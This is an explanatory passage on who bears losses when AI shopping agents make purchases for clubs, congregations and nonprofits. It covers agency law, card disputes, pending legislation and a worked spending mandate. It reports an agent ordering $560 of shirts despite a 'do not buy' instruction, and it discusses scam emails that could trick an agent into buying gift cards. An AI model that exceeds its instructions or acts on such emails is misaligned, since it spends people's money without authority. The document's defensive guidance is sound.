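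Under section 2.03 of the Restatement (Third) of Agency, the club is bound by the order if the shop reasonably believed that whoever placed it had authority to act for the club, and that belief came from something the club did. Here the treasurer opened the shop account, saved the club's card in it and gave the agent the login. The shop never saw the instruction, so the club would probably owe the $560. Likewise, if a board limits its agent to $100 per purchase but the shop has no reason to know this, the shop can usually enforce a $240 order.

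An agent can't create apparent authority by itself. If a stranger's agent orders boots in the club's name and asks for an invoice, the club has done nothing to make that agent look authorized. A shop also can't rely on an appearance it has reason to doubt. If an agent presents a signed mandate that covers only searching, the shop could hardly claim it believed the agent could buy. Limits that a merchant can see therefore help the organization in a dispute as well as at the checkout.

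The club could make its position worse in two ways. If it hands out the shirts at its next meeting, it has probably ratified the purchase. If it stops using an agent but leaves the card and login in place, the shop can reasonably keep accepting orders until someone tells it the agent may no longer buy for the club.

Lawyers developed these rules for human agents. A comment in the Restatement treats computer programs as instruments of the people who use them, which would make the order the club's own act even without apparent authority. Nearly every US state has also adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (1999), under which software can form a contract even if no person reviewed what it did. The federal E-SIGN Act (2000) adds the condition that the software's action must be legally attributable to the person it binds. A club could argue that an order placed against its express instruction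 is not legally attributable to it.

Courts have mostly held organizations responsible for what their software does. In *State Farm v. Bockhorst* (1972), a US appeals court held an insurer to a policy that its computer had reinstated, and blamed the error on the company's staff. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that its chatbot was responsible for the wrong answers it gave.

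*Quoine v. B2C2* (2020) involved something closer to a purchase. Singapore's Court of Appeal upheld cryptocurrency trades that programs had made at about 250 times the market price. To decide whether one side had knowingly exploited a mistake, the court considered what the programmer knew when writing the software. That test suits a program that always responds to the same input in the same way, but a language model's developer can't foresee a particular purchase, such as an order of T-shirts.

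None of these cases involved an AI agent shopping for a club. *AI Agents are not ready* questions whether agency law can handle such agents. It argues that an agent has no single principal, because trainers, hosts, application developers and users all shape what it does, and that the threat of liability cannot deter software. The paper suggests redistributing responsibility across the companies that supply AI. This could help a club recover money from its agent's provider, but the shop would still have a claim against the club.

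### Following the $560

If the treasurer disputes the T-shirt order, the claim could pass through all the parties:

1. The treasurer asks the shop to cancel the order or take the shirts back. The shop may agree even if it doesn't have to, because customers may blame it for the agent's mistake. One interviewee in Fortune's *AI shopping agents are coming* (2026) called this "perceptual liability."
2. If the shop refuses, the treasurer disputes the charge with the card issuer. The issuer will probably treat the purchase as authorized because the club gave the agent access to the card.
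3. If the issuer accepts the dispute anyway, it credits the club and tries to recover the money through a chargeback. Davis Wright Tremaine's *The Next AI Frontier* (2025), an article by a law firm, explains that this moves the loss to the merchant's bank and ultimately to the merchant, unless the merchant can prove that the transaction was properly authorized and authenticated.
4. The card network's rules govern the chargeback. The network does not normally pay for the shirts.
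5. If the club still has the loss, it can claim against the agent's provider for ignoring the instruction.

The law is least settled at the last step. *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026), by another law firm, Goodwin, concludes that the result will depend on what the user said, what the agent understood and what records exist. "Do not buy" is about as clear as an instruction can be, so the club would have a better case than most. In Goodwin's harder example, an agent books a connecting flight that meets every stated preference but leaves one hour to clear customs and recheck the bags. The traveler could argue that a usable ticket was an implied condition.

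The terms of service may also limit what the provider has to pay. Large merchants can negotiate contracts that shift the risk to the agent's provider, but Goodwin notes that smaller merchants have less leverage. Clubs have even less, and few clubs would pay a lawyer to recover $560.

Visa has started to require better evidence from companies that provide agent payments. According to Goodwin, these companies must register with Visa, verify the user's instruction, enforce controls that match it and keep records. Compliance can protect a company from Visa's penalties, but customers can still sue the company for exceeding the authority they gave it.

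Issuers can avoid some disputes by refusing agents' purchases, as JPMorgan does when customers have given an agent their card number. PYMNTS reported in November 2026 that agents were already using cards from Bank of America, Capital One and Citigroup.

### Consumer protections and organizational accounts

Much of the US law on payment disputes protects only people who use an account for personal, family or household purposes. An incorporated nonprofit does not qualify, however small it is.

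| Rule | When it helps | Does it cover an organization's account? |
|---|---|---|
| Regulation E | Unauthorized electronic transfers, including debit card payments | No |
| Regulation Z, unauthorized use | Somebody without authority uses a credit card | Usually |
| Regulation Z, billing errors | The buyer did not accept the goods, or the seller did not deliver them as agreed | No |
| Uniform Commercial Code, Article 4A | Unauthorized wires and many business transfers | Yes, with weaker protection |

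Regulation E gives even consumers little help when their own agent makes a mistake. Goodwin explains that the rule presumes a transfer is authorized if the consumer gave the agent the credentials, even if the agent went beyond what the consumer intended. The fact that Regulation E excludes organizations matters more when a thief copies a debit card number. The law limits a consumer's loss, while a club depends on its card agreement and the network's "zero liability" policy, which may exclude some commercial cards.

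A credit card is safer in that case. Regulation Z generally limits a cardholder's liability for unauthorized use to $50, including on business cards, though an issuer and an organization with ten or more employee cards can agree on different terms. But use is unauthorized only if the person using the card had no actual, implied or apparent authority, so the limit probably wouldn't cover the T-shirts.

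Under the billing-error rules, a consumer could also argue that they never accepted the shirts. A club with a business card can make this argument only if its card agreement or the network's rules allow it.

Under Article 4A, a bank and its customer can agree on a security procedure. If the procedure is commercially reasonable and the bank follows it in good faith, the customer generally bears the loss even if nobody authorized the payment. In *Choice Escrow v. BancorpSouth* (2014), thieves sent $440,000 from a company's account. The company had declined the bank's offer to require two people to approve each transfer, and a US appeals court ruled that it had to bear the loss. An organization whose treasurer turns off dual approval so that an agent can pay bills faster could be in the same position.

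Small charities fare better in the UK, where payment rules give those with an annual income below £1 million much the same protection against unauthorized payments as consumers. But a charity that has given an agent its login may find it hard to show that the agent's payments were unauthorized.

### What the card companies promise

Under its current terms, Mercury holds a business customer responsible for its agent's purchases, just as for an employee's purchases on a company card. The business keeps its normal right to dispute a transaction, and Mercury's usual fraud process applies if an outsider steals the card details. The club could therefore dispute shirts that never arrived, but probably not shirts its agent ordered by mistake.

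American Express announced a more generous policy, Amex Agent Purchase Protection, in April 2026. It said that "in the future" it would protect eligible customers from charges caused by an agent's error. The summary terms in American Express' *The next generation of commerce* cover US credit cards. The agent must be registered with American Express and must send it the purchase intent that the customer authenticated. The customer must first try to return the item, if possible. American Express would then cover the full price and other reasonable charges resulting from the error.

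The policy might not cover Luitel's shirt. The user told the agent not to buy anything, so there may be no authenticated purchase intent for the agent to send. Coverage would be much clearer if the agent had bought a blue shirt after the user approved a red one. American Express also warns that it may reject claims based on subjective requests such as "best" or "really nice," so "nice shirts for the hiking club" would be a poor instruction.

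It is doubtful whether American Express's protection against incorrect AI purchases has started. Kiplinger's *Who Pays When AI Orders Something You Don't Want?*, from November 2026, describes the company as the only credit card provider currently offering such protection, but American Express had said only that it would come in the future, with full terms to follow.

The company's first live connection to an AI agent is ChatGPT Wallet, which OpenAI launched in November. The user reviews the items and the total, then approves each purchase with a fingerprint or face scan. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Wallet With Amex, Mastercard and Visa* (2026) reports that users keep their card's existing protections for eligible disputes with businesses, such as those over defective items. The approval also records what the user authorized, which would make it harder to blame the agent for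 that purchase.

*ChatGPT Wallet rolls out to more American Express cardholders* (Apetrei, 2026) reported on December 4 that the wallet accepts American Express's US consumer and small business cards. The article mentions each card's ordinary benefits but not Agent Purchase Protection. A nonprofit with a small business card should ask American Express in writing whether the protection is in force and covers its card.

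Mastercard's public position is mainly about prevention. In *What if a rogue AI agent goes on a spending spree?*, Umoh describes an agent that stays within its budget but books a nonrefundable flight for the wrong date. Mastercard's president, Ed McLaughlin, told her the key is knowing which agent is buying, who permitted it and what it may buy. He also said a person should be able to say no. Umoh reports no promise to refund the flight.

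### What officers and trustees owe

If the club can't recover the $560, its members may ask whether the treasurer should repay it. An officer's personal liability depends on whether they took reasonable care. A bad purchase alone doesn't make them liable, because a careful person can still choose an agent that makes a mistake.

In California, directors of a public benefit corporation must act in good faith, make reasonable inquiries and use the care of an ordinarily prudent person in a similar position. They may rely on reports from officers, employees, committees and professional advisers whom they reasonably trust. The statute does not list software among these sources, so directors who rely on an agent's monthly summary may not have the same protection.

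Under the Uniform Prudent Management of Institutional Funds Act, a charity that hires an outside investment manager must take care in choosing the manager, setting the scope of the work and periodically reviewing the manager's actions. The rule doesn't cover purchasing software, but a court would probably ask similar questions about an agent. A treasurer with a written limit, a record of a trial run and initialed bank statements would have good answers, unlike one who gave the agent the login to the main account and never looked at it again.

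The federal Volunteer Protection Act (1997) shields unpaid volunteers of nonprofits from many claims by outsiders, provided they were acting within their responsibilities. It doesn't cover paid staff, gross negligence, conscious indifference to other people's rights and safety, or lawsuits by the nonprofit against its own volunteer. In some places, an officer who arranges a purchase for an unincorporated club may be personally liable to the shop. An officer who connects an agent to a personal card owes the card issuer regardless, and has to ask the club for reimbursement.

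When an agent wrongly spends money from a restricted fund, the organization owes that money back to the fund, even if the seller is entitled to keep the payment. If an agent spends $40 from a congregation's organ fund on hallway paint, the shop can keep the money because it delivered what the agent ordered, but the congregation still owes the organ fund $40. The treasurer should restore it from unrestricted money as soon as possible, with a second person's authorization, and report the error to the board even though the amount is small.

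If the agent spent $900 and the congregation has no unrestricted money to replace it, the problem is more serious. The state attorney general can usually enforce a donor's restriction, and a court may order directors or trustees who breached their duties to repay the fund. In England and Wales, trustees may have to repay the loss themselves, although the court or the Charity Commission can excuse those who acted honestly and reasonably. A board that knew its agent could spend from restricted funds and did nothing would have a weaker claim to be excused.

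### The AI AGENT Act

Senator Mark Warner of Virginia introduced the AI AGENT Act, S. 5051, on July 21, 2026, and the Senate referred it to the Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation (U.S. Senate, *AI AGENT Act of 2026*, 2026). It is not law. If both houses don't pass it before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, it will lapse and have to be reintroduced.

The bill would let users appoint an AI agent to act for them on large online platforms, and would require those platforms to give agents access on fair terms. Agents, and in effect their providers, would have to follow users' instructions and expectations, avoid foreseeable harm, use the care of an ordinarily prudent person and keep real-time records (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026). Users could not waive these duties, so a provider could not escape them through its terms of service. Providers would register with the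 Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which could remove those that broke the rules.

An earlier discussion draft, the Office of Senator Mark Warner's *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (2026), would let a user ask for the agent's records, which would help with the T-shirt dispute. An agent could not pass its authority to another company's agent without the user's express and specific permission. The draft covers platforms with more than 50 million US customers or subscribers, so it would not apply to a local print shop's website. It gives rights to "each end user" under a heading that refers to individuals, so a nonprofit may not qualify. It also treats a user who runs their own agent as a provider, so a club that did this might have to register with the FTC.

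Even if it passed, the bill would not determine when an agent can legally bind its user or how to divide losses between users, sellers, platforms and providers, according to Davis Wright Tremaine. It also doesn't address agents that operate a user's web browser as if they were the user. Luitel adds that it would not expressly require a chain of evidence across the different companies. The bill directs the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to identify or develop standards for proving what a user delegated. NIST has proposed separate work on agents' identity and permissions, but that would start with agents operating inside organizations.

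UK and EU rules also leave gaps. In the UK, an online seller must tell a consumer the total price just before the order and have the consumer acknowledge the obligation to pay. CMS's *AI shopping agents* explains that these duties fall on the seller, not directly on the agent's provider, although the provider might be engaging in an unfair practice if the agent's design prevents the seller from complying. An incorporated charity is not a consumer under these rules. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which member states must apply from December 9, 2026, covers software, but it compensates individuals for injury, damaged property and lost data, not for an unwanted purchase.

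Since January 2026, California has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly caused harm from arguing that the system acted autonomously. The rule would apply to a club if its agent harmed someone, and to the agent's provider if the club sued it.

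## A spending mandate worked through for a congregation

The board should write down the agent's spending limits before giving it a card, because written limits make it easier for the treasurer to explain a bad purchase. The mandate below is for an invented congregation whose agent orders hospitality supplies, such as coffee and paper cups, from a budget of $6,000 a year. The congregation also holds a $1,500 gift that the donor restricted to youth work.

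### Run, ask or forbid

*Mandato* (Racioppi, 2026) describes software that sits between an agent and its tools and checks every action against a signed mandate. Each permission in the mandate belongs to one of three classes. The software carries out an "auto" action immediately, holds a "confirm" action until a person approves it, and blocks a "forbid" action and records the attempt. It also blocks any action that no permission covers.

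Racioppi deliberately keeps the language for writing these rules simple. A rule can test whether a value equals another, appears on a list, falls within a range or starts with certain characters, or whether a field is filled in. The software can therefore always decide quickly and explain its decision in one line per rule, such as "$165 is more than $150." A new treasurer can read these rules without a programmer's help, whereas rules in a full programming language could grow into a program that nobody could audit.

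Simple rules can't determine whether a purchase is sensible. Mandato copies the mandate's purpose into every log entry but never checks whether a purchase fits that purpose, and Racioppi acknowledges that a permitted action can still be a bad idea.

Under Racioppi's decision rule, an action goes ahead if any "auto" permission fits it, even if a "forbid" permission fits it too. This could surprise a treasurer. If a congregation let its agent buy anything at the supermarket but separately forbade gift cards, the agent could still buy gift cards there. It is safer to list what the agent may buy.

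Mandato is still being built, and the paper includes a plan for testing it but no results. Mandato also works only if the agent has no other way to reach its tools, and a supermarket's website takes orders from anyone. A congregation can still write the three classes into its agent's instructions and use a card to enforce the amounts.

### The mandate

| Term | Wording (illustration) | Who enforces it |
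|---|---|---|
| Authority | The board approved this mandate at its December meeting. Only the board can raise a limit. | A person |
| Purpose | Refreshments for people who gather in the church building | The agent's instructions, and a person at review |
| Responsible officer | The treasurer, or the board chair when the treasurer is away | A person |
| Fund | The hospitality budget only. The youth gift is in a separate account. | The card, which draws only on the hospitality account |
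| Per purchase | $150, including tax, delivery and tips. An item bought in parts counts at its full price. Orders for the same need within seven days count together. | The card for each charge, and the agent's instructions for combined orders |
| Per month | $500 per calendar month | The card |
| Payee list | One supermarket, one warehouse club, one coffee supplier and one restaurant-supply shop, each by name | The card if it can restrict merchants, otherwise the agent's instructions |
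| Allowed items | Coffee, tea, milk, juice, bottled water, snacks, cups, plates and napkins | The agent's instructions |
| Forbidden items | Gift cards, alcohol, tobacco, anything for youth work, and anything that renews, including free trials | The agent's instructions, and a person who reads the receipts |
| Delivery | To the church's address only | The agent's instructions |
| Ask first | Kitchen equipment, a new shop, any total above a limit, and any order that gets no reply | The agent's instructions |
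| If nobody answers | The agent buys only what it could have bought without asking. | The agent's instructions, with the card as a backstop |
| Records | The request, the reason and the itemized receipt, in a shared folder within two days | The agent's instructions |
| Review | By the 10th of each month, the financial secretary compares the card account with the receipts, and the card's settings with the minutes. | A person |
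| End date | December 31, 2027, or the day the treasurer leaves office, if earlier | The card for the date, and a person if the treasurer leaves |
| Stopping the agent | The treasurer, chair or financial secretary freezes the card, disconnects the agent and cancels open orders. | A person |

The financial secretary does the review because the treasurer controls the card. The Charity Commission for England and Wales, in *Internal financial controls for charities* (2024), advises charities to send card statements to someone other than the cardholder. The financial secretary also checks the card's settings, because a treasurer who can change the limit in an app could raise it without a vote.

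Not every card can enforce all of these limits. Ramp's *How is a per-transaction spend limit set on an individual card?* lists per-purchase and monthly limits, merchant restrictions and automatic lock dates, but says that availability varies. A Mercury card lacks a per-purchase limit. A weekly limit of $150 could replace it, but would allow at least $600 a month. If the treasurer used a debit card and topped up its account to $500 on the first of each month, the balance would cap spending at $500 a month.

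Twelve months at $500 come to $6,000, so the monthly limit also keeps spending within the yearly budget if the mandate covers exactly 12 calendar months. A mandate from January 15 to the following January 14 would fall in 13 calendar months and allow $6,500. Time zones can also make an extra month's limit available. According to Stripe's *Issuing spending controls*, its monthly periods start at midnight UTC, which is 7 p.m. the evening before in New York in winter. A card set to lock at the end of December 31, New York time, would have another $500 available for its last five hours, so the treasurer should lock it that afternoon.

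The per-purchase limit mentions tips because Stripe warns that tips and fees can be added later and push a charge over its limit. A $145 grocery order could become $160 after a $15 tip to the driver.

The card may also help enforce the records term. Mercury (2026) introduced a setting that locks cards with overdue tasks. If the setting works for agent cards and counts a missing receipt as a task, an agent that stopped filing receipts would soon be unable to buy anything.

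### Seven requests

Suppose each of these requests arrives in a month when the agent has not yet spent anything.

| Request | With the card limits alone | Under the mandate |
|---|---|---|
| $140 of coffee from the coffee supplier | Goes through | Run |
| A $280 urn, in two orders of $140 | Both go through | Ask |
| The usual cups, plates and napkins, now $165 | Fails | Ask |
| $100 of supermarket gift cards, requested by email | Goes through | Forbid |
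| $120 of plain T-shirts for the youth group, from the warehouse club | Goes through | Forbid |
| A free trial of a grocery delivery service, then $15 a month | The trial goes through | Forbid |
| $240 of bottled water before a storm, in orders of $140 and $100 | Both go through | Run the $140 order, ask about the rest |

The card limits alone would block only the paper goods, which are among the most harmless requests on the list. The other results depend on the agent following its instructions, or on a person noticing afterward that it didn't.

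**Coffee.** The coffee satisfies every term. The agent orders it and files the receipt.

The restaurant-supply shop offers to split the urn's price into two orders of $140. An item bought in parts counts at its full price, so the agent must ask the treasurer to approve the full $280. If the treasurer approves, the treasurer should buy the urn with the congregation's ordinary card and leave the agent's per-purchase limit unchanged. The treasurer should also lower the agent's monthly limit to $220 for the rest of the month. Otherwise, that month's hospitality spending could reach $780.

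The usual order of cups, plates and napkins cost $138 in the spring but now costs $165, which is over the agent's limit. The agent can send the treasurer the full cart and a smaller one that fits the limit, but it can't split the order to stay under the limit, such as by buying the napkins two days later. If the price has risen for good, the treasurer should ask the board for a higher limit, because approving the same exception every month would in effect raise the limit without a vote.

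The youth gift might well cover T-shirts, but somebody has to read the donor's letter to find out, so the agent passes the request to the treasurer and buys nothing. If it ignored its instructions and bought the shirts anyway, the hospitality budget would be $120 short, but the youth gift would be intact because the card can't draw on it.

**The free trial.** The trial costs nothing today and no later charge would come near $150, but the service would cost $165 over the 11 months after the free one. Goldberg warns in *AI Policy for Canadian Charities* that an agent told to "handle the booking" could accept terms or charges that the charity never intended. Whether a renewal charge goes through also depends on the card. Ramp's agent cards don't support renewals, while Mercury suggests using its agent cards for subscriptions. Even if the charge fails, the congregation may still owe the fee,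 so the agent should not sign up.

The congregation needs $240 of bottled water because it plans to open its hall to neighbors during the storm, and the treasurer is on a plane. Bottled water is an allowed item, and the mandate's purpose covers people sheltering in the hall, so the agent can order $140 worth at once. The remaining $100 is for the same need, so the agent asks the board chair. If the chair doesn't answer either, a member can buy the rest and ask the board for reimbursement.

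Unlike an urn, the water is still useful if the agent buys only half of it. If someone made up the storm to trick the agent, the congregation would still have $140 of drinking water at its own address.

### The email from the pastor

The gift-card request is a well-known fraud. The FTC (2019) warned of emails in a pastor's name, often from an unfamiliar address, that asked for popular gift cards and then for the number and PIN on the back. In the usual story, according to a later FTC warning, the cards are for a mission project or a surprise for the staff. The surprise gives the recipient a reason to tell nobody, and the sender says the request is urgent.

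The fraud is still common. In August 2026, someone posing as the pastor of a North Carolina church asked members for two $200 Apple gift cards. One member replied, but nobody lost money (WSOC TV, 2026, *Church members targeted in scam using pastor’s name, gift card request*). A Texas woman lost $23,000 to someone who impersonated her pastor by email (Graves, 2026, *Grimes County woman loses $23,000 after scammer impersonates her pastor via email*). In October, a New Hampshire parishioner lost $2,000 to someone posing as the rector (Ebrahimi, 2026, *Phishing scam costs parishioner $2,000 in gift card fraud*).

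An agent could make the fraud faster. A person has to buy a card and send the numbers, which gives them some time to have doubts. An agent that could buy electronic gift cards and send email might do both within a minute.

Correct names and dates are weak evidence that a message is real. The Texas Attorney General believes that scammers take details from churches' websites and online bulletins. The FTC advises calling somebody at the place of worship on a number known to be real, never one from the email. The agent should therefore alert the treasurer using the contact details in its settings and not reply to the email. The treasurer can then call the pastor and warn the members, who may have received the same message.

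Unlike the picnic mandate, this one forbids gift cards outright, since coffee hour never requires any. If the congregation wants to give grocery cards to families in need, a person should buy them. *Directories, scammers, and gift cards, oh my!* (Scriven, 2026), written for United Methodists in the northwestern United States, recommends a consistent process for such requests.

If the agent fell for the email anyway, it could buy $500 of gift cards before the card stopped working. The Texas victim had no such limit and lost 46 times as much.

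### The most the congregation could lose

The largest loss before anyone looks depends on how many times the monthly limit resets between reviews. Rho, which sells business cards, resets its monthly limits on the first of the month, and the calculation assumes that the congregation's card does the same:

largest loss = $500 × number of calendar months that the gap between reviews touches

A week can include the end of one month and the start of the next, so even a weekly reviewer could find that $1,000 has been spent. If reviews happen on the 10th, the time between monthly reviews also includes parts of two months, and the time between quarterly reviews includes all or part of four.

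| Review | Largest loss before anyone looks | A $40 mistake repeated every week |
|---|---|---|
| Weekly | $1,000 | $40 |
| Monthly | $1,000 | Up to $200 |
| Quarterly | $2,000 | Up to $560 |

Weekly review therefore doesn't lower the worst case, though the loss can't exceed $500 in a week that falls within one month. Its main advantage is catching small repeated mistakes sooner, such as a weekly order of the wrong milk. To lower the worst case, the congregation would also need a weekly limit. With a limit of $150 a week, the time between weekly reviews would overlap at most two limit periods, so the loss couldn't exceed $300.

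The true maximum could be slightly higher because tips can be added late and Stripe's spending totals can lag by up to 30 seconds. The calculation also assumes that the agent can't use any other card.

For this congregation, monthly review is probably enough if the bank also texts the treasurer about every charge. The Charity Commission advises monthly reconciliation, with a second person checking the result. Quarterly review would save the financial secretary eight sessions a year but double the possible loss to a third of the annual budget.

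### A club with no staff

A hiking club with a $1,200 refreshments budget could use the same terms with smaller limits, such as $60 per purchase and $100 a month. If the committee reviewed the spending only at its quarterly meetings, the club could lose $400 before anyone looked. A monthly check by the secretary would reduce that to $200.

The club should also leave the "run" class empty at first. If its agent buys something twice a month, it will need 24 approvals a year, which shouldn't be a burden. The treasurer can approve each purchase and the secretary can read the account. Where a charity has too few people to separate duties fully, the Charity Commission suggests that all trustees review the transaction reports. A club could do this by attaching the month's charges to its committee papers.

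The mandate should expire at the annual meeting, when officers change, so that an agent set up by a former officer doesn't keep making purchases for years. The new treasurer can ask for a new mandate.

The club may have trouble getting a suitable card. Mercury accepts nonprofit corporations, including religious ones, but requires a formation document filed with the state, which an unincorporated club doesn't have. According to Chase's *You can open your Unincorporated Business Association or Organization account*, such a club can open an account, but the secretary or acting secretary has to do it at a branch. Since Chase has blocked some agents' purchases, the club should ask about agents before it opens the account. Otherwise, it can use a wallet that prompts an officer to approve each purchase.

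The Charity Commission recommends against preloaded cash cards because they lack a transaction history. Although a card might be a simple way to cap the loss, a reviewer needs that history to check the agent's receipts.

### A nonprofit with grant-funded programs

A nonprofit with several grants needs a separate mandate for each. Suppose one funder gives $2,700 for after-school snacks from September to May, and another gives $1,800 for a reading program. The snack mandate could allow $300 a month for nine months. Its purpose and allowed items should come from the grant agreement. The program manager should help write them, because the treasurer may not know what the funder agreed to.

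Each grant should also have its own card or fund. In Ramp's instructions for agent purchases, the agent first picks a fund to pay from, then creates a single-use card number that works only at one merchant and only up to a set amount. The card number is a good control on where the money goes, but a person should choose which grant it comes from. The nonprofit can make that choice in advance by giving the snack agent access to the snack fund only.

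Shared purchases belong in the "ask" class. If the two programs will share $90 of paper, somebody has to decide how to divide the cost and record the reason. An agent could propose an equal split, but that might charge one funder for the other's program.

An agent with $300 left on May 30 could spend it on snacks for the summer, when the program is over. To prevent this, the mandate could require approval for every purchase in the last month of the grant and lock the card when the grant ends. The agent could also underspend, because a monthly card limit doesn't carry unused money forward. If it spends $200 in September, the finance officer would have to raise a later month's limit by $100 to use the whole grant.

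The Charity Commission requires charities to spend each restricted fund according to that fund's rules and show it separately in their accounts. The agent should therefore record the grant's code with each receipt, and the reviewer should check the codes before the nonprofit reports to the funder. The grant agreement may require more, such as competing quotes or a minimum period for keeping records.

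### What published charity policies leave out

Exponential's *Your Church Needs an AI Policy, and Here's How To Start* (2026) cites a survey in which 78% of church leaders used AI at least weekly, but only 9% of churches had a formal AI policy. The Diocese of York's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Usage Policy for Employees* covers approved tools, confidential data and checking what AI writes, but has no rules for an agent that spends money. Charity Excellence (2026), a UK charity resource, tells charities to monitor and audit AI tools used in finance, but doesn't explain how.

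The most detailed published template is Charity Law Group's *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, from a Canadian law firm. A charity that adopts it must approve each agent in writing, list the agent's tasks and the accounts it may use, and name the person responsible for it. The agent needs human confirmation before it makes financial transactions "of any kind" or accepts terms of service. The charity must also be able to suspend the agent immediately, and must test this when the agent starts work and at every later review. The congregation should copy this test, for example by freezing the card and having the agent try to buy a $5 box of tea.

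Under the template's defaults, the agent would need confirmation even for the $140 of coffee. Charities can approve exceptions in writing, so a board could adopt the template and attach a spending mandate as an exception. But the board would have to write the mandate without help from the template, which has no amounts, cumulative budget or payee list, no rule for split orders or restricted funds, and no deputy for a responsible person who is away. The template also doesn't specify what information the person confirming a payment should have.

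The template also assigns review of the agent's activity to the person responsible for the agent. This is a weakness for spending, because a treasurer who set up the agent and confirmed its purchases would also be checking them. The template lets the charity choose between monthly and quarterly review but gives no basis for the choice. A board could use its card limit to calculate how much it might lose under each schedule.
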